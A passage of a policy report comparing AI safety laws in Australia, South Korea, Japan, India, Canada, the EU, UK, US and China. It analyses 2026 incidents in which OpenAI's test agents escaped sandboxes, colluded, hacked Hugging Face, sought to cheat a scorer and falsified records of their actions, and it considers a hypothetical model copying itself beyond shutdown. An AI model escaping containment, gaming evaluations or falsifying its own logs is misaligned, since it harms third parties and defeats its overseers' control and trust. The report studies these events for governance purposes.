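Parliament passed a different law on 25 November, the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act. Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026) reports that social media, gaming and chatbot companies will have to take "appropriate action" to keep users safe and write a risk assessment at least once a year. Fines can reach A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In early December the law was awaiting royal assent, and the duty begins a year after assent. The law protects users of online services from harms such as harassment and addictive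 design. It would have been little help in June, because an internal agent that attacks a government server has no users in this sense.

The Medicare breach was only one reason for Australia's change of policy. Albanese promised legislation in July, two months before he heard about the breach, and he has repeatedly said that AI companies need a "social licence" to operate. The breach seems to have added frontier safety to a programme that was mainly about jobs, data centres and copyright. It also gave ministers an Australian example, which is easier to explain to voters than a hypothetical pandemic.

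### South Korea's two kinds of duty

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 without a domestic incident to prompt it, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Legislators combined many separate bills into one statute that promotes and regulates the AI industry, which helped it win support from both main parties.

The Act has a high-impact tier for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as health care, energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring and loans. Providers must manage risks, explain the system's results as far as is technically possible, and have people oversee it. A provider that isn't sure whether its product is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. Like the EU's high-risk tier, the high-impact tier doesn't cover dangerous general-purpose models that have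 no listed use.

Article 32 of the Act sets separate duties for operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI lifecycle, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Because it did so by presidential decree, it can change the threshold without a vote in the National Assembly.

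A system that passes the threshold must also meet the decree's conditions about how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people. Officials reportedly said when the law took effect that no existing model met every condition. If so, the duty in Article 32 initially applied to nobody. That would avoid burdening Korean companies while they tried to catch up with American ones, but it would leave the ministry without information about models that were already dangerous.

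It is unclear how far the duty extends before release. A lifecycle normally includes development and testing, but the Act defines an AI developer as a business that develops and provides AI. A company whose prototype escaped before release could argue that it had not yet provided any AI.

The penalties are small. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. If a company's risk assessment under Article 32 is poor, the ministry must first investigate and order the company to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The order is likely to matter more than the fine, since openly defying it would damage the company's relations with the government. But the Act does not give the ministry a clear emergency power to recall a model from the market.

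The Act also covers foreign companies that serve Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. This gives Korean officials someone to contact, although they would find it hard to inspect a laboratory abroad. The Act provides a legal basis for the Korea AI Safety Institute, whose mandate includes loss of control. The Act itself refers to danger to life, safety and rights, but does not mention catastrophe or extinction.

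### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, places duties on companies but sets no penalties for ignoring them. Businesses must try to use AI to improve their work and must cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests and give advice and guidance. The law also set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every other minister.

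Japanese legislators wanted to encourage AI adoption, which had been slow, and Japanese officials often get results by persuasion. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. Persuasion is useful when the harm is visible and the company cares about its reputation in Japan. It would help less with a danger inside a foreign laboratory, because Japanese officials might never hear of it and could not demand the company's records.

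Japan's Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under the law in December 2025. The plan's main aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It treats risk largely as something that could reduce public trust in AI, and mentions false answers, bias, crime, disinformation and threats to national security. It does not seem to treat extinction or a global catastrophe as a separate category, or to set a level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model.

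The plan's most practical measure for severe risk is to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024. Officials want to increase its staff from a few dozen to about 200, roughly the size of the British institute. More testers could help Japan recognise dangerous models. But they would still need a developer's permission to examine a model, and the minister who received their warning would have no specific power to act on it.

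### India's guidelines on loss of control

India's technology ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines, drafted by an expert committee, in November 2025. The guidelines say that existing laws can deal with many of the risks and that India does not yet need a separate AI statute. "Innovation over restraint" is one of their seven principles. India was preparing to host the next international AI summit in February 2026 and wanted to offer poorer countries a model that did not require a large regulator.

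Even so, unlike the Korean and Japanese statutes, the guidelines name loss of control as a risk. The committee lists it with malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risk and threats to national security. It recommends human oversight, and automatic limits for systems that act too quickly for people to supervise. In automated share trading, for instance, nobody can approve each order, but an exchange can halt trading when prices move too far. Such limits could also help contain an AI agent on its operator's own network.

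The committee assigned the work to several bodies. An AI Governance Group of senior officials coordinates policy across ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, does research, develops tests and works with other countries' institutes. Sector regulators, such as the central bank, enforce existing laws. The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents.

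None of this is binding on developers. A company in Bengaluru whose model escaped during a test could report it to the database but would not have to. Existing rules would apply only in part. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours. That requirement might cover an attack on another company's server. It would less clearly cover a copy that did no damage, which is also true of China's reporting rule.

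### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada came closer than Australia, Japan or India to giving a minister the power to stop an AI system. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, keep records, and tell the minister if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm.

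The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system or making it available if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, if it knowingly or recklessly released a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. Individuals could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day.

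The bill's weakness was its definitions. The government left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics objected that they could not tell which systems the bill would regulate. In November 2023 ministers proposed amendments that named classes of use, such as hiring and health care, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. AIDA also defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. That definition would have covered a pandemic, but it might not have covered a permanent loss of human control if nobody could point to a particular injury or loss.

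AIDA died in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau, who was resigning as prime minister, had parliament prorogued, which ends unfinished government bills. The new government under Mark Carney did not revive it. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said he would emphasize regulation less and economic benefits more. Trade tension with the United States also made it riskier to adopt a law that mainly affected American companies. These circumstances had little to do with whether the risks had shrunk, and a government with a majority and another year might well have passed the bill.

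The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, is now the main body that studies severe AI risk. It funds research, some of it through the research organisation CIFAR, and works with other countries' institutes on testing, but it cannot require developers to provide their models. Solomon held a public consultation on a new national AI strategy in October 2025 and postponed its publication to 2026. A strategy can give the Institute more money or new priorities, but the minister would need a new act of parliament to gain the power to stop an AI system, as AIDA would have allowed. No such act seems to have passed by 4 December 2026.

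### The five countries on the four questions

| | Is catastrophic or existential risk named? | What brings a model under a duty? | Which body holds the risk? | What can it compel or stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Planned duties refer to "serious risks", not yet defined | Nothing specific yet; planned for companies with "frontier AI", also undefined | AI Safety Institute; a regulator is planned | No specific power over frontier developers yet; evaluations, incident reports and penalties are planned |
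| South Korea | Not in the Act; the institute's mandate includes loss of control | High-impact use, or 10^26 operations plus further conditions | Ministry of Science and ICT, with the AI Safety Institute | Can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation; fines up to 30 million won |
| Japan | Apparently not as a separate category | General duty to cooperate, with no threshold | AI Strategy Headquarters, with the AI Safety Institute | Can investigate and advise; no fines |
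| India | The guidelines name loss of control | Nothing specific; the guidelines are voluntary | AI Governance Group, with the IndiaAI Safety Institute | No specific power over model developers; sector regulators keep their existing powers |
| Canada | Not in the lapsed bill | Nothing specific since AIDA lapsed | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No specific power; AIDA would have let a minister stop a system |

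## How the frameworks handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody died, and OpenAI could still switch the agents off because they worked from its own computers, but the attack resembled the hypothetical escapes described in earlier sections. The EU's rules probably required OpenAI to report it. California officials decided that their law did not. The UK and the US federal government had no specific reporting rule for developers, and no government had a clear power to stop the tests.

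### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software weaknesses. One was a research model it never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold in a version with more safeguards. The company had turned some safeguards off for the test, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

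OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and it seems they were looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat.

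Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. By 16 July it had told the public and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, and told Hugging Face that day. It announced its role on 21 July.

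OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff investigated a security alert, traced it to a test, and decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents' activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents got online again. It later accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

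Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so it matters which of these dates counts as the discovery. If the law had required OpenAI to report near misses within 72 hours of discovering them, and discovery had been dated to 27 June, officials would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If discovery had been dated to 20 July, the 72 hours would have started a week after the attack ended.

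The public has mostly had to rely on OpenAI for this history. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and agreed not to examine how it had investigated or responded to the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

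### Disclosures by other companies

Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Google and Meta had disclosed nothing similar at that point, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that their silence did not mean nothing had happened. By November, Google and Meta models had also entered other firms' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* ("California sues OpenAI over hacking attacks").

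OpenAI's list of incidents also grew. It includes the Australian Medicare portal, which an agent entered in June. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* also reports unexpected activity on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has referred to 80 known incidents. Such totals depend on how carefully companies look for incidents and how much they choose to disclose, so they are a poor guide to which company has the safest models.

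### California decides the attack was not reportable

In January 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) identified California and EU law as the source of safety regulations for frontier developers such as OpenAI. If any government could expect a report on Hugging Face, it was probably California or the EU.

California's SB 53 has four categories of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the attack did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the attack might meet each condition individually but doubted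 that it met them all, and considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest to show.

A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records evaluated contained some falsification. In the cases observed, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The state could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could reply that the scorer only marked the test. These findings strengthen the case that deception occurred, but they are much weaker evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe.

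KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion applies to a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That was 16 days before the researchers published their findings, and the office does not seem to have changed its position since. The law implies that if the attack had met the threshold, a report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after 20 July. It is unknown whether OpenAI sent the office a report anyway, because such reports are exempt from public records requests. A company spokesperson said only that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

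Officials might not have learned much from a compulsory report. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the state's reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have filled it in without mentioning May or June. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask for more, including whether similar incidents had happened before and how the company plans to restart its tests safely. They suggest that a company could send a brief notice first and the details after the emergency, so that its engineers aren't distracted while responding to it.

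SB 53 would not have let officials stop the tests, so Bonta has turned to older laws. He opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed more information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The other breaches support its claim that the problem is common, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care.

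Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its allegedly risky practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, though the state may count them differently. A court order would matter more than the penalty because it could govern how a laboratory runs its tests, which SB 53 leaves to the company. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and such cases can take years.

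Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes the vetoed one, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He may be right, because the bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. However, the state would have had to show that the incident increased the risk of critical harm.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. It proposes requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident. The rule might not cover an agent that escaped onto the internet and took nothing, although officials would learn a lot from such a case. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (2026) on implementing SB 53, also concludes that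 California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### The EU probably required a report

OpenAI has signed the EU Code, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models to the AI Office within five days. An attack that gave agents administrator-level access to part of another company's systems seems to qualify. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July, 10 days earlier than under SB 53. Both OpenAI's duty to report and the 25 July deadline are inferences from the Code.

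The unreleased research model accounted for most of the agents' activity, and OpenAI could argue that EU law does not apply to a model it kept for research in the United States. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and was commercially available. If OpenAI had used only the research model, the agents could have done nearly as much damage, and the company would have had a much stronger argument that it had no duty to report.

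It is unknown whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office or was among the companies that received the Commission's requests for information in late August.

The Commission could not have stopped the tests in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Since then, it could have investigated GPT-5.6 Sol and, if the legal conditions were met, restricted its sale in the EU. It probably could not stop tests in California on a model that nobody in Europe uses. These limits are mostly inferences from the Act, and no court has ruled on them.

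A report to Brussels might also have helped American officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with other governments under suitable agreements. They criticise some US state laws for restricting how officials share what companies tell them about internal models. Under such laws, a warning about a national security risk could stay in a state agency that lacks the staff and authority to deal with it.

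### The UK and US federal government had no reporting rule

Based on the legal texts alone, no UK law specific to AI defined the attack as an incident or required OpenAI to report it, and no UK minister or regulator could have ordered a laboratory in California to stop testing. Data protection law might have required Hugging Face, the victim, to notify the Information Commissioner's Office if the agents had exposed personal data about people in Britain, but Hugging Face knew much less than OpenAI about why the attack had happened. It is unknown whether OpenAI told the AI Security Institute before it told the public.

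British ministers responded with plans for incident reporting, first in Kanishka Narayan's October speech and then in Andy Burnham's proposed compact, but neither created a duty to report.

Similarly, no US federal statute specifically required a developer to report such an attack, and no federal agency had a specific power to halt the training or testing behind it. Both points are inferences from the law as it stood. OpenAI says it spoke to government authorities, but what it told them and exactly when are unknown.

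Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to the case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law mainly punishes intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face.

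Federal and state officials have therefore mostly opened inquiries and requested information. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over possible dangers to consumers, and that a separate group of attorneys general from 15 states has sought information about the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Members of Congress had already demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

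Some officials have described the case inaccurately. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says the research model was for internal use only. The difference matters because a rule that applies only from release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage.

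### What OpenAI did without an order

OpenAI took the most effective measures itself, and no regulator is known to have ordered any of them. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation and cut the test environment's outside connections. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It also notified affected organisations and published a long technical account.

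Few regulators could have acted within five days, so this response is good evidence that voluntary action can be fast. It is weaker evidence that companies will act without outside scrutiny, because Hugging Face had already alerted the police and the public before OpenAI discovered its own role. In the Medicare case, the victim had not noticed the breach, and OpenAI's warning came 83 days after it happened.

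### The same attack with 60 deaths

Suppose the agents had broken into a hospital network instead, and 60 patients had died because doctors could not see their records.

California would now clearly require a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if more people were in imminent danger. Even one of the 60 deaths would be enough to require a report if the state could show that OpenAI had lost control of the model. But SB 53 would still give officials no power to stop the model, and its penalty would be for failing to report, not for the deaths.

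The deaths would not speed up the EU report, because the Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. But the deaths would help the Commission use its existing powers, because officials could more easily show an urgent risk of serious damage.

The UK would gain the most powers. If the hospital were in Britain, ministers might be able to make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, and the police could consider corporate manslaughter. The regulations could restrict a British data centre but could not directly control one in California. The US federal government would gain no power specific to AI. It could open a criminal investigation or try to use general emergency powers, though OpenAI could challenge their use in court.

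### A model that nobody can shut down

Now suppose nobody has died, but the research model has copied itself to rented servers in several countries and OpenAI cannot shut down the copies. Many researchers would find this more alarming than the hospital attack, because the danger could keep growing.

California might not require a report, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The state would have to rely on the law's category for deception. The EU Code treats a model copying out its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. However, OpenAI could again argue that the Code's duties do not apply to an unreleased American model.

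None of the frameworks gives officials a specific power at this step. Recalling the model from the European market or ordering OpenAI to stop training would not affect the copies. Officials would need to act against the companies that own the servers. The UK government rejected an amendment that would have let ministers shut down a data centre in such a case, though ministers could try emergency regulations if the threat were serious enough. The US bills with shutdown powers have not passed.

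China is probably best placed to act within its own borders, because the Cyberspace Administration has informal authority over companies. It would still need other governments to deal with copies abroad, and its new incident channel with the United States could help.

### The main frameworks on the four questions

The table compares the frameworks as they stood on 4 December 2026, leaving out bills and promises.

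| | Is catastrophic or existential risk named? | What brings a model under a duty? | Which body holds the risk? | What can it compel or stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes, in policy documents; the 2023 white paper names existential risk | No duty specific to frontier models | AI Security Institute monitors it; ministers answer for the response | Institute tests by agreement; no specific power to stop a model |
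| EU | The Act uses "systemic risk", which covers CBRN risks and loss of control | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | AI Office, within the Commission | Can demand information, test models, and restrict or recall them; no explicit power to halt training |
| California | Catastrophic risk, defined by deaths, injuries and damage; extinction is not separate | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | Penalties up to $1 million per violation; no power in SB 53 to stop a model |
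| US federal government | Both, in a 2022 law that puts no duties on developers | No duty specific to frontier models; the accord is voluntary | Shared: CAISI tests models, and Homeland Security and FEMA coordinate assessments of catastrophic risk | Can investigate under general laws; no specific power to stop a model |
| China | Loss of control, in non-binding guidance | Offering a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Cyberspace Administration of China, mainly for content and cybersecurity | Can block or suspend a public service; informal authority over companies goes further |

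## Whether a framework should single out the largest harms

The EU and three US states place special duties on the few developers whose models could cause the largest harms. Some critics think governments should concentrate on harms that are already happening, and others think the existing laws single out the wrong kind of catastrophe. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about values, such as how much people today should give up to prevent one that may never happen.

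### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. That year the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Such critics worry about racial bias in automated decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. They also suspect that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it distracts from what their current products do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the criticism to the global South. It argues that the existential framing reflects the fears of wealthy countries and overlooks people who are already suffering, and it cites misinformation in Kenya.

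Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the UK. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, others read five about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated all of these.

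The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

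The experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can worry about pandemics and unfair hiring at the same time, but an official can't use the same hours to plan for a loss of control and investigate a benefits system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

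A better test would compare budgets, staff and legislative time before and after a government took up extreme risks. The evidence so far is mixed. The UK's institute dropped bias from its remit when it changed its name, but it took on fraud and child sexual abuse material, which are also present harms. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but kept its systemic-risk rules on schedule. Late technical standards and complaints from business are more likely causes of the delay than a focus on extreme risks, which critics could blame.

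*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, suggests that people should care about present harms, later disasters and the connections between them. One connection, described in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that present harms can make a later disaster worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods had already destroyed trust in a health ministry, the ministry would struggle to contain an engineered pandemic.

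Emphasising present harms may also win more public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from message testing, that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, while people become more concerned when they hear about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health.

Two ministers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how officials should divide their time, because one gives priority to people AI is harming now and the other to a larger number it might harm later.

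### Whether the risk is too speculative for law

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years, and that it was highly likely they would not within ten. It thought a catastrophe with thousands of British deaths and tens of billions in damage was unlikely within three years, but did not rule one out. It wanted ministers to monitor these possibilities without being distracted from AI's opportunities and "more limited immediate risks".

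The three-year forecast runs until February 2027, and nothing had contradicted it by 4 December 2026. But the committee was less confident that anyone would see a catastrophe coming. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that catastrophic AI risks, unlike pandemics, have no agreed warning indicators. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". This is a problem for any government that plans to legislate once the danger becomes clear, because it needs some way to recognise that moment.

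Some of the committee's technical evidence is now out of date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told it that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a system would need in order to overcome human resistance. In September 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 experts published its analysis of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents cooperated for several days and tried to hide their actions. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

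The attack makes those conditions less speculative. It is weaker evidence that a future system could overpower everyone, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records opinions ranging from implausible to likely. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher estimated a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) critically examines two publications that predict disaster within about a decade. Both rely on a chain of three events, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and then turns out to have lethal goals. If each event had a 50% chance of happening once any earlier ones had happened, the chain would have a 12.5% chance, which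 is far from certain but alarming for a risk of extinction.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprepared for serious harm. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous capabilities easier to miss. Waiting may therefore not produce better evidence.

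### An expected-harm calculation

A common way to make decisions under uncertainty is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists this product as one of several meanings of "risk", but warns that data on unprecedented events may be scarce or unreliable.

Suppose a licensing rule for frontier models would cost $2 billion a year and would cut by a tenth the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 10 million people. Suppose also that the government values each life saved at $5 million. All these figures are invented.

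| Yearly chance of the pandemic without the rule | Expected deaths prevented each year | Value of preventing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $50 billion |
| 1 in 2,500 | 400 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $50 million |

At a chance of 1 in 100, the rule is worth 25 times what it costs. It breaks even at 1 in 2,500, and at 1 in 100,000 it is worth only a fortieth of its cost. It would take years to learn from experience which probability was right, because even at 1 in 100 there is about a 90% chance of no such pandemic in ten years. It would be just as hard to check the assumption that the rule reduces the risk by a tenth.

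If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the rule breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 2 million. Supporters of strict rules can take this as a reason to act on very small probabilities. Sceptics can reply that the method is flawed, because people can imagine many disasters this unlikely and no government can pay to prevent them all. The sceptics are right that a guessed probability this small should not determine policy by itself. But better data would not settle the whole dispute, which is partly about values. Some people think extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

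The calculation is more useful for comparing policies. A duty to report escaped models might cost $20 million a year and reduce the same pandemic risk by only 1%. It would break even at a probability of 1 in 25,000, a tenth of the break-even probability for the licensing rule. Uncertainty about the size of the risk is therefore a much weaker objection to reporting duties than to expensive restrictions. A government facing that uncertainty has a better case for starting with cheap rules, particularly if they also produce evidence.

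### Harm that builds up without a single incident

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very advanced AI system causes an abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative disaster, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

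Her main example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can get into networks through badly secured household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

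SB 53 might cover the cyberattack in this story, but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. A developer could correctly report that its own model had contributed very little.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that needs no final trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replace people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve them. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

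Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of influence to be hard to reverse, because losing it in one area weakens people in others. If workers lost their wages, the government could support them with payments, but they would then depend on a government that needed them less. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. A developer that followed the EU Code and tested its model for deception and self-replication might find nothing wrong.

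Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglect people's capacity to organise and resist. Workers who lost their jobs might strike, for instance, or elect a government that restricted AI. The objection is serious, though a little harsh on Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that resistance becomes harder once employers don't need workers and AI-assisted police can predict protests. History offers only rough parallels for judging whether people would react in time.

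People with different values also disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people remain rich and comfortable but no longer direct the economy or the state. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who cares mainly about health and income might not consider it a catastrophe.

A legal test for either kind of gradual harm would need something to measure, a level that triggers action, and someone with a duty to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They do not say where the tipping points are, and Kasirzadeh does not set threshold values either.

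A government could adapt the stress test used in banking to accumulative risk. Every year, regulators would check whether hospitals, payment systems and power grids could operate for a week without their AI systems. If two of the three failed, ministers would have to present a repair plan to parliament. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, alongside central control of the most advanced AI development.

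For gradual disempowerment, a statute might require the government to publish the share of welfare decisions that no person reviewed, and require a parliamentary vote if that share exceeded half. The threshold would be arbitrary, and officials could stay below it by approving decisions without reading them. But the rule would at least force politicians to discuss the loss of human review while they could still reverse it.

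Assigning responsibility is the hardest part. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single agent or defining event causes a gradual loss of control, which means much of the work has to happen after companies release their models. Fining one developer would make little sense for a change that thousands of employers and agencies brought about together. Climate law deals with a similar problem by setting national limits on emissions, but human influence has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide.

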